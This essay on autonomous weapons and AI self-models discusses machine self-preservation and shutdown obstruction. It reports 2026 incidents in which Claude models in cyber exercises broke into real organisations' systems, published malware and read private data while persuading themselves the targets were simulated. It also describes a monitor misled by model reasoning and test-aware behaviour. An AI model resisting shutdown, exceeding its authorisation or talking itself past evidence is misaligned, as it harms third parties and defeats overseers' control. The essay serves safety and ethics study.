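A machine that can predict its own shutdown or destruction may act to prevent it, even without fear. If it can work out that being switched off would stop it from finishing its task, preventing the shutdown becomes a step in the task. Researchers have observed some language models obstructing a shutdown in laboratory tests, although many models comply and the results depend heavily on the instructions.

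In a weapon, the effect might be much less dramatic and so harder to notice. Suppose the designers of an expensive drone count its loss as 20, on the same scale as L and M. If the drone holds fire, there is a 50% chance that the target is hostile and destroys it, but it is safe if it fires first. This adds 10 to the expected loss from holding fire. With L at 99 and M at 1, the threshold falls from 0.99 to 0.89, so an attack at the threshold has an 11% chance of being wrongful instead of 1%. The drone reduces the risk to itself by increasing the risk to other people, even though nobody programmed it to disobey.

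The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* takes the opposite view, that AI is dangerous because it does not care about self-preservation. It argues that people fight to survive, and that their wish to survive leaves room for diplomacy. It cites wargames in which models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were more likely than humans to escalate.

Those wargames are weak evidence for this explanation. All the models in such experiments presumably lack a survival instinct, so this lack cannot explain why they behave so differently from one another. In Touchent's experiment, for example, some models always launched a nuclear strike in a situation where another never did.

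The Strategist is right that a model advising a president has no city or family to lose. Making it value its own survival would be a poor substitute, because it might then recommend a first strike to protect the data centre it runs in. Leaders hold back from war largely because of what it would do to other people and to their country. A designer who wants the same restraint in a machine has to include those losses directly, as the formula does with L.

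Mark Bailey, who heads the department of cyber intelligence and data science at America's National Intelligence University, makes a better argument about what machines lack. In The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), an interview for a U.S. Army podcast, he said that killing places a psychological burden on people, which can restrain some of the brutality of war. A machine would probably not feel that burden. This is a reason to keep people involved in killing, and giving a machine a wish to survive would not supply the same restraint.

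Self-preservation is therefore the greater danger in a weapon. It would remove the advantage Arkin claims for robots, that they can hold fire until a target is confirmed. A military that lets them wait will, however, lose more of them.

### Four break-ins

Anthropic's tests of its Claude models in 2026 show what a wrong situational self-model can do. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own test records. On 30 July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September, the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* disclosed a fourth incident.

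All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve secret information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. Their instructions also did not specify which systems they could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic builds into its public products.

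Claude Mythos 5 found a way onto the internet within about 30 actions. To reach its fictional target, it set out to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python users get their software. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, and at one stage looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's live database.

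Early on, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be unacceptable. It then concluded that the internet it was using was not real, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. It treated this date as a sign of staging, although the date was correct. When the security scanners installed the package, the model treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

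The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. While searching for it, the model ran a long series of checks on whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's system. It eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped.

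Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its assigned target, then discovered a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked the company's systems in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another error in the set-up. It tried seven more times over the rest of the session, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

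Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other models or tried to hide what they had done. It has also agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI.

### Explaining away the evidence

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to think they were in a simulation. By September, it thought instead that the models had read the evidence selectively and pursued their tasks recklessly, and that Anthropic should not have relied so much on what Claude said it believed.

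Anthropic took each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it to a fresh copy of the model, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgement of this kind. The model could identify the evidence, but stopped doing so once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic also paused the record at different points and asked the model about real-world harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 88% of answers shortly after choosing the plan, but in almost none by the time it published the package.

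The threshold rule cannot restrain a machine that adjusts its probability estimate to suit the attack. At one point Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. Anthropic then asked why the model was going ahead when it had said it would not attack a real target. The model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2% and carried on.

Anthropic also edited the records and reran the models from the point of the edit to test whether their stated beliefs had caused their actions. The result was clearest for the internal research model, which stopped every time Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and never stopped when the statement said it was simulated. For this model, a wrong belief about its situation determined whether it attacked.

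The belief mattered less for Mythos 5. When it was given stronger evidence just before committing to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often. In one run it wrote "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless". Only a plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated route instead.

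Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was real but was wrong about what it was authorized to do. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate at which the model engaged the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. A situational self-model can therefore be right about where the machine is and still cause harm because it is wrong about what the machine may do.

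A separate incident suggests that the set-up error was not the only cause. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

### How far the incidents apply to weapons

Most armed drones run software far simpler than Claude, and it does not assess whether it is in a simulation. The incidents therefore have little bearing on a drone that matches camera images to a list of targets. They are relevant to language models that plan strikes, and still more to autonomous software that attacks computer networks for a military. Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that AI could already help with every stage of a cyberattack, though they thought it was weakest at deciding what to do once inside a network. Mythos 5 has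 since planned and carried out a multi-stage attack without human help.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use because people do not usually tell Claude to carry out cyberattacks. This is reassuring for most customers, but a military would buy such a system to carry out attacks. The system's targets would also disappear, as the research model's did, and its orders would sometimes be impossible to carry out.

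Anthropic suspects that its models lean towards believing they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulations. Since war is rare, a military would also train its systems mostly in simulators and exercises, so a weapon may acquire the same bias. If a strike-planning system mistook a real operation for an exercise, it might propose targets that it would otherwise have ruled out.

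Physical weapons have protections that the tests lacked. An army can load inert warheads for an exercise so that a drone's mistaken belief about the exercise cannot kill anyone. This protection fails if somebody loads live warheads by mistake, just as somebody left the internet connected.

Commercial pressure on Anthropic also has a military equivalent. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them to accept failure when a task was impossible. It chose the other, partly because employees found it much more usable and partly because it suspected that training a model to accept failure made it lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. An army testing two versions of a drone might likewise prefer the one that used more of its warheads.

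### Testing a machine that recognises tests

If a machine behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose a weapon recognises 90% of its tests and errs in 1% of those, but errs in 10% of the other tests and in 10% of its attacks in combat. Testers will measure an error rate of 1.9%, about a fifth of the true rate in combat. Running more of the same tests will make the 1.9% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 10%.

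In the break-ins, models made the opposite error and behaved worse because they thought nothing was real. Such beliefs also make tests hard to interpret. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which it was. The results therefore cannot establish what those models would do to a real company.

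A military would have difficulty interpreting any test involving civilians, because testers can't put real civilians in front of an armed machine. If the machine fires at a dummy pushing a pram, it may have failed to recognise the figure as a civilian, or it may have recognised that the figure was a dummy. Testers can learn something by comparing how the machine behaves in more and less realistic versions of the same scene. The safest result would be for the machine to hold fire in both.

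A machine's account of its situation can also mislead the people or software checking it. Anthropic found that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

### Unpredictability

None of these dangers requires a machine to be conscious. In his interview, Bailey warned that AI in weapons may be hard to predict and therefore hard to control. A coffee maker that he has set for six o'clock will not wait until seven on the guess that he is sleeping in. An autonomous system can behave in several ways, and nobody can be sure what it will do. Militaries expect the equipment they buy to perform the same way in the same conditions, and Bailey doubts that anyone can guarantee this for AI whose workings nobody can explain.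 In an essay for Scientific American, he argued that trust depends on being able to anticipate behaviour.

The internal research model, for example, stopped during the incident when it recognised a real company, which looked reassuring. But when Anthropic reran it from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If its choices were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

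Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that some of this unpredictability is mathematically unavoidable. In their example, a robot guard must decide whether to release an engineer who has written the software for a railway switch. The robot has the complete code and should release her only if the code would never send a train into a group of workers. They prove that no program can decide this correctly for every possible piece of code.

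Their proof builds on Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose that some checking program always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker predicts that the second program will finish, that program runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right. Englert and his co-authors add that the same limit makes it harder to verify a robot's own moral behaviour.

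This rules out a universal checker, including a self-model that could predict everything its machine might do, but it may still be possible to prove that a particular weapon will obey a particular rule. Engineers can write code simple enough to check, and can add a separate lock that prevents the weapon from firing outside a certain area. The unpredictability of large language models is a bigger practical obstacle, because their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that no engineer wrote.

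A self-model may make an armed machine more or less predictable. A drone that reports a bent wing gives its operator information they would otherwise lack. But if a machine's behavior depends on whether it thinks it is in an exercise, its operators have to predict what it will think as well as what it will see. Bailey suggests changing how the American military rates the readiness of new technology, so that an AI system could lose its rating when the context changes. The context also changes when a machine forms a new belief about its own situation, but people may not notice that change.

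### Which self-models help

A body self-model is the kind most likely to improve safety, because the machine can keep checking it against its own movements, which an enemy would find difficult to fake. It can still add to the danger by keeping a damaged weapon in use. A drone that learns to fly with a bent wing may carry on attacking with a cracked camera, when a simpler drone would have crashed. Damage should therefore lower the weapon's confidence in its target identification as well as change how it flies.

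A competence self-model helps if people have tested its estimates in places like the one where the weapon is operating. Elsewhere the weapon should hold fire or ask a person, even if it reports high confidence. Overconfidence may be worse than having no self-model, because a commander may give more freedom to a weapon that appears to know its limits. The experiment with fresh copies of Mythos 5 suggests also having a separate copy estimate q without seeing the plan or what the weapon has already done. That copy's estimate would be less likely to be biased in favor of the attack, though the copy would share any fault in the software's perception.

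A weapon benefits from some information about its situation, such as whether it is inside its permitted area, whether its orders are still valid and whether it can reach its operator. Information about its own survival or whether it is being tested helps much less with identifying targets and creates most of the dangers. Designers can leave this information out of simple software, but they cannot easily keep it out of a language model, because the model has been trained on a great deal of text about AI systems, tests and shutdowns.

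If a military uses such a model anyway, the model should treat every target as real, even in exercises. It should also be able to end a task it cannot complete. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with permission to end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. People outside the weapon should be able to stop it without the model's cooperation, so the switch that cuts power to the warhead must be out of the model's reach.

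## Whether a machine could bear responsibility for killing

A court can try soldiers who kill prisoners, along with any officer who gave the order. If an autonomous weapon kills prisoners and nobody ordered it to, it may be unclear whom to try. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for such a killing, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons.

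### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this for reasons of its own, such as a calculation that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for anybody else. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

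The argument starts from the just war premise that an army may fight only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. If nobody can be, Sparrow writes, "we treat our enemy like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Courts also need someone to prosecute, or armies will have less reason to obey the law. Sparrow allows that accidents happen in any war and that sometimes nobody is at fault, but he objects to weapons that would typically leave nobody responsible for the deaths they cause.

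The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the military that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the military took on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their adult children do.

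The officer who launched the machine is a more natural choice to hold responsible. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands off target, because he knew this could happen. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. He thinks it fails for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what the machine does but no longer determine it.

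Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it, but none of this would punish the robot if it did not suffer.

Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be held responsible for them. In Sparrow's view, an army that declared the commanding officer responsible would risk punishing officers for things they could not prevent, so using the weapon is unfair either to the people it kills or to the officer who uses it.

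### The commander who accepts the risk

The comparison with child soldiers is the weakest part of the argument. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in Uganda and neighbouring countries. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone who lacks the skill or moral judgement to use it is negligent and responsible for the result. A driving instructor who hands a learner the keys and walks away is responsible if the learner crashes, even if the learner was nearly ready to pass the test.

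Simpson and Müller accept that some killings leave a gap in responsibility. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not have foreseen the murder, nobody was fully responsible. But nobody had armed the boys and sent them out to kill, whereas an army deploys a weapon for that purpose.

Himmelreich (2019) also rejects the premise about commanders because, he argues, they have some control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He adds that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command. Commanders can decide not to launch a weapon even if they cannot choose what it does after launch.

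How much blame the commander deserves depends on what he could have known. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks surrendering soldiers on one mission in 1,000. A commander who knows this and orders 2,000 missions should expect it to happen about twice. The killings are foreseeable even though he cannot tell on which missions they will occur. If thorough testing had revealed no such attacks, he would be much less to blame.

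The commander did not intend the deaths in either case, so Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to punish him as if he had ordered the bombing. But if he knew the figure and launched anyway, it would be fair to punish him for recklessness.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026 resemble Sparrow's case, because nobody intended the models to attack real companies. But people could find human mistakes behind the attacks without first deciding whether a model can be guilty.

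In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and that an AI system can record the information it used and the options it rejected. Such a record provides evidence for holding the commander to account and does not absolve him. Filler thinks the real ethical problem is that the machine may not be predictable enough. This fits the example of the 2,000 missions, where the commander's blame depends on what he could foresee.

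### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Some deaths would remain that nobody could have foreseen or reasonably prevented. Simpson and Müller compare them to failures of other engineered systems. If a bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, and strengthening it would have taken money from better uses, nobody is to blame for the deaths. A company may also sell a malaria drug knowing that it will make one patient in 1,000 hallucinate. The company is responsible for the harm and may owe compensation, but it has done nothing wrong if the drug is valuable enough.

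They propose that governments set a required level of reliability for autonomous weapons in the same way. Engineers would be to blame for building a weapon below the standard, commanders for using a weapon outside its intended conditions, and officials for failing to regulate these weapons. If a weapon met the standard and still killed a civilian, there might be nobody to blame.

Simpson and Müller require the weapon to put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and at as little risk as technology allows. They compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam could burst, but the villagers are better off if it makes them less likely to drown.

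This is a good answer to Sparrow's premise that someone must answer for every death. The relatives can learn who approved the weapon, what risk that person accepted and why, even if nobody did wrong. In practice, however, the government sets the standard for a weapon that protects its own soldiers and puts foreigners at risk, and those foreigners cannot vote that government out. This differs from drug regulation, where the regulator serves the people who take the drug.

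In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add a different objection to Sparrow's premise. If a machine never made a mistake, they argue, it is hard to see why it should matter that nobody could answer for one. Sparrow replies that using such a machine would still disrespect the people it killed. His case then depends on an idea about dignity rather than on the responsibility gap.

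### What a self-model would add

A machine with a self-model may seem a better candidate for blame than one without. Skerker and colleagues list ten abilities that an agent needs in order to have duties. They include acting intentionally, knowing how one's actions affect others, responding to reasons, having interests that matter morally and appreciating other people's rights. To bear the blame for a killing, an agent must understand the reasons against it, be able to answer for it and be open to punishment.

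A self-model supplies only a small part of the understanding needed to bear responsibility. It may predict that a drone is about to hit the wrong vehicle, but it does not explain why hitting a bus is worse than missing a tank. The designer makes that judgement and encodes it as a number in the threshold rule for holding fire.

To answer for an act, a machine would have to give the reasons that produced it. But Lindsey inserted a word and got Claude to accept it as one it had intended. An investigator who questioned a weapon built on such a model might get a fluent explanation that had little to do with the cause of the attack. A log would be better evidence, but Skerker and colleagues deny that a machine gains a sense of self by logging its actions. In their view, it would also need to feel the value of its own life before it could appreciate the value of anyone else's.

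A self-model does not make a machine punishable, because a machine can represent its own destruction without suffering at the prospect. Not everyone thinks punishment requires suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes make mistakes, engineers have good reason to build them to respond appropriately to blame. Arkin's "ethical adaptor", which takes away a robot's weapons as its guilt number rises, is a crude design of this kind.

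Whether that is enough depends on what punishment is for. If it is meant to prevent the next crime, the adaptor may work better than prison. But Sparrow imagines a grieving relative who asks whether the machine has suffered enough, and changing a number would not satisfy that person.

A machine's self-model may most affect the responsibility of people. Suppose a drone reports that it is only 70% sure of its targets in fog, and an officer orders it to attack anyway. If it then hits an ambulance, the officer cannot claim that he had no warning. If the drone had wrongly reported 99%, suspicion would fall on whoever tested its estimates. A good competence self-model therefore narrows the responsibility gap without making the machine responsible for anything.

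### A machine that could suffer

Sparrow sets a demanding test for holding a machine responsible, even one capable of suffering. If people punished it for a bombing and later found that another weapon had carried out the attack, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged the machine and owed it compensation. He doubts that any machine will ever pass. One that did would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would matter as much as losing a soldier. Using such machines would therefore defeat the armies' purpose in wanting robots, which was to avoid putting soldiers in danger.

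Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, uses this dilemma to argue that the gap does not exist. If an autonomous weapon is a real agent that makes decisions, it bears responsibility for them, and it also has rights, or at least interests that deserve moral concern. If it is not, the responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it would in any other complicated project that people carry out together. He had already criticised Sparrow's argument in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*.

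Robillard is confident that weapons belong on the second side, because he thinks no AI will ever be conscious. He likens the claim that enough computing power will produce consciousness to an appeal to magic. Many researchers would disagree, but his argument against the responsibility gap does not depend on AI never being conscious. He admits that dividing responsibility among hundreds of people is difficult, and suggests borrowing from the law on defective products, under which a company can be liable without being at fault. He also worries that talk of a gap encourages designers to think they are not responsible.

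The trouble with his argument is that some agents, such as ten-year-olds, make real decisions without being fully responsible for them. Sparrow's point was that machines might be in the same position. Simpson and Müller have the better reply, which is that whoever arms an agent that isn't fully responsible and sends it to fight is responsible for what it does. This reply works even if Sparrow is right about the machine.

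Children and animals also show that being able to suffer does not make a being responsible for its acts. A cavalry horse can feel pain and fear, but nobody would try it for a war crime. An army that gave its machines the capacity to suffer might end up with weapons that could be wronged but not held responsible. It would have to justify sending them to fight, as it would with horses, and its officers would remain responsible for the people the machines killed.

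A fully responsible machine would raise harder questions. Armies usually justify risking soldiers' lives on the grounds that the soldiers volunteered or that their country had a right to conscript them. A machine designed to want to fight would not have volunteered in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see what it would owe the country that built it. Sparrow also asked whether such machines should have rights under the Geneva Conventions. If they did, they could presumably surrender, and an enemy who captured one would have to treat it as a prisoner.

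There is no agreed test for whether a machine can suffer, so an army might not know whether its own machines could. It would be safer not to try to build a machine that can suffer, and the responsibility gap is not a good reason to try, since people can answer for what their weapons do.

### Dignity

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if someone were always held responsible for the deaths. The best-known is Christof Heyns, a lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings. He wrote in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that these weapons may be unacceptable because robots should not have the power of life and death over people. He told the UN's Human Rights Council that "machines lack morality and mortality," according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013).

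Heyns later argued that dignity protects people from arbitrary death, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the particular case and decided that force is necessary. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, thinks this misidentifies what is wrong with killing by machines. A sophisticated machine could consider each case at length and accept its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, which an exhausted soldier might not do, but it would still lack consciousness. On this version of the argument, the killing is wrong because a thing without experiences decides to kill someone who has them. Each person's life matters to them from the inside, and the machine cannot appreciate this because it has no experiences of its own.

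Haiden then asks why that should violate the victim's dignity, and finds no conclusive answer. Heyns feared that people who can kill by pressing a button will come to think of their enemies as vermin. Whether they do depends on the people, and governments could require them to count and justify every death. Another possible reason is that victims cannot plead with a machine. But designers could program it to stop when people throw down their weapons, and surrendering to it might be safer than surrendering to angry soldiers.

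The weapon might also take away its users' chance to act morally, but they still decide whether to launch it. The most promising suggestion is that using such a machine expresses disrespect. Haiden compares this to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The pianist may well feel insulted, but he may also be pleased if the critic is widely read and the review helps his career. Whether the act is an insult therefore depends on how people interpret it.

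Older weapons are a problem for all these versions. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may kill people he never sees, with a shell that cannot appreciate anything. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves argued that there is no real difference in respect between autonomous weapons and those that armies already accept. Simpson and Müller agree, and think people accept artillery because they are used to it. They expect the horror of killer robots to fade as robots become common, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

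Mines are a less helpful example for defenders of autonomous weapons. Many countries agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, which Sparrow thinks are wrong partly because nobody decides who will die. In *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), he noted that an army can use mines without endangering civilians, such as on marked and fenced ground around a base. If mines are wrong even there, the danger to civilians cannot be the reason.

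Artillery is harder for him to explain. In an earlier article, also called *Robots and respect*, he accepted that the strongest form of the argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If a person kills by means of the robot, whether this shows disrespect is largely a matter of convention. He still thought such a convention enough to justify a ban. Conventions can be worth enforcing, as rules about the treatment of corpses are, but they change, and one that rests on present unease gives less reason to reject a weapon that would save many civilians.

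A conscious machine would remove the objection as Haiden states it, because one conscious being would then be killing another. Consciousness alone would not satisfy Heyns, because a machine might feel pain and have no idea what death is. Skerker and colleagues think an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs to kill them, although dogs are conscious. The machine would also have to understand what it was taking from its victim, which might be difficult if its owners could restore it from a backup. If it did understand, it would closely resemble the machine soldier in Sparrow's dilemma, and the army would have to justify sending it. A self-model without consciousness would not answer Haiden's objection, which concerns what the machine experiences.

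### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that there is something wrong with using a machine to kill even if it always picks the targets a good soldier would. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out part of their case.

They first argued that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because programmers have to give a machine rules and no set of rules captures moral judgement. They cite the philosopher John McDowell, who held that applying even subtle rules mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Philosophical Disquisitions replied that a machine can learn principles from sample cases without anybody writing them down. Language models have since made this reply much stronger, because they can discuss moral problems that nobody wrote a rule for. Whether they are exercising judgement is still disputed,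 but the way people build them no longer settles the question.

Their other argument concerns motives. Just war theorists since Augustine have held that soldiers should fight with the right intention. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, so a machine does not act for reasons. Purves and his co-authors compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule of war but gives no weight to the lives he takes. Many people would be uneasy if an army deliberately recruited such soldiers.

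One reply is that a machine that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones, such as hatred or revenge. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) concludes that, as far as motives go, such a machine is preferable to ordinary soldiers, who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right reasons. The argument that machines lack the right reasons favours soldiers only if we assume they have better motives than real soldiers tend to have.

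Another question is how much motives should count. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Purves and his co-authors accept that such a difference in error rates could outweigh their objection about motives. They also accept that the objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary one, because only the smarter mine chooses whom to kill. Yet they consider the smarter mine better at sparing civilians, which suggests that the objection should not carry much weight by itself.

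Skerker and colleagues, who include two of the same philosophers, later based the argument on abilities instead of motives. They suggest thinking of soldiers as having given up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who have given up the same right in return. A soldier can make this exchange only with someone capable of having duties. An enemy who acts from hatred has that capacity but a machine does not, so the soldier has never given the machine permission to attack. They compare the officer who uses an autonomous weapon to an accountant who has permission to see a client's papers but sends them to another firm.

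But an accountant may also run the papers through software, and few clients would say he had shown them to somebody else. Skerker and colleagues reply that a sophisticated weapon is more than a tool because it picks the target, and that it can do this well without moral understanding if it makes fewer mistakes about facts and timing. But software can also pick out suspicious payments, and the accountant is still the one who reports them. Skerker and colleagues do not claim to have made a conclusive case against autonomous weapons, and one of the three admits that he finds the thought of being killed by a robot no worse than the thought of being killed by a terrorist.

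## A human who must approve each attack

When software proposes a target, the simplest safeguard is to require a person's approval before any attack. The person may notice that the machine has made a mistake. Somebody also has to apply the law to the particular case, for instance by weighing harm to bystanders against a military advantage that no sensor can measure. And if the attack turns out to be unlawful, a court knows whom to question. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, gives similar reasons and adds that human involvement can increase public trust.

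A person can be in the loop without doing any of this. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, objects that "in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the person's involvement. An officer who studies a target for an hour is in the loop, and so is one who clicks "approve" without reading. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, write that what matters is whether the person can understand what the system is doing, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome.

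### What the person needs

An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander who learns at 2:47 a.m. that an ally's software has recommended a target with a confidence of 0.94. The ally's staff, whom the commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. He has ninety seconds to decide, and his legal officer has thirty seconds to advise him. He can ask a question or two in that time but cannot repeat any of the staff's work, so his approval depends almost entirely on people and software he cannot check.

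More time helps only if the person can use it to check evidence the machine has not used. If software mistakes a clinic for a barracks because its satellite image is old, a person who studies the same image for an hour will probably make the same mistake. The Cove suggests that the legal officer first use evidence the staff hold independently of the AI to judge whether the target is lawful.

The same problem limits the value of a second approver. Suppose two people each catch 60% of the machine's errors. If they work from different evidence and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 84%. If they look at the same screen and miss the same errors, they still catch only 60%.

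The person also needs training in how the machine fails and what its numbers mean. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* raises the question of how a soldier should interpret a "59% chance of attack", which might seem like either roughly even odds or a warning.

Finally, the person must be free to say no. The Cove reminds officers that they can, but a formal right may not be enough. An officer whose superiors count targets per day, or who must justify refusals but not approvals, has a strong reason to approve. If an attack goes ahead when the officer does not answer, the officer is supervising the weapon rather than approving its attacks.

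### Evidence on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. People may act on a wrong recommendation or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

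People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But some switches could have corrected mistakes, so these percentages do not directly measure automation bias.

In 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of switching to it, compared with 18% for the public. Being told that the adviser had been tested extensively made the cadets switch nearly twice as often but had little effect on the public.

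The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. They identified 77% of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, little better than guessing. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the study cannot show which part of their education or experience helped.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so this figure would mean that the cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and had nothing to change.

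People defer much more when they cannot check the answer. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, and the participants decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they did not know that its opinions were random.

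When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online, below the 50% expected from guessing. The participants were not soldiers, and the task was nothing like real targeting. But an officer whose only evidence is the machine's recommendation would also have nothing to check it against.

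In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found almost the reverse when people could see for themselves. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian cadets video clips of a person taking out a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadets had to decide whether to shoot. It made no significant difference whether the AI labels on the screen were correct, wrong or missing, even after the researchers darkened and blurred the footage for a second group.

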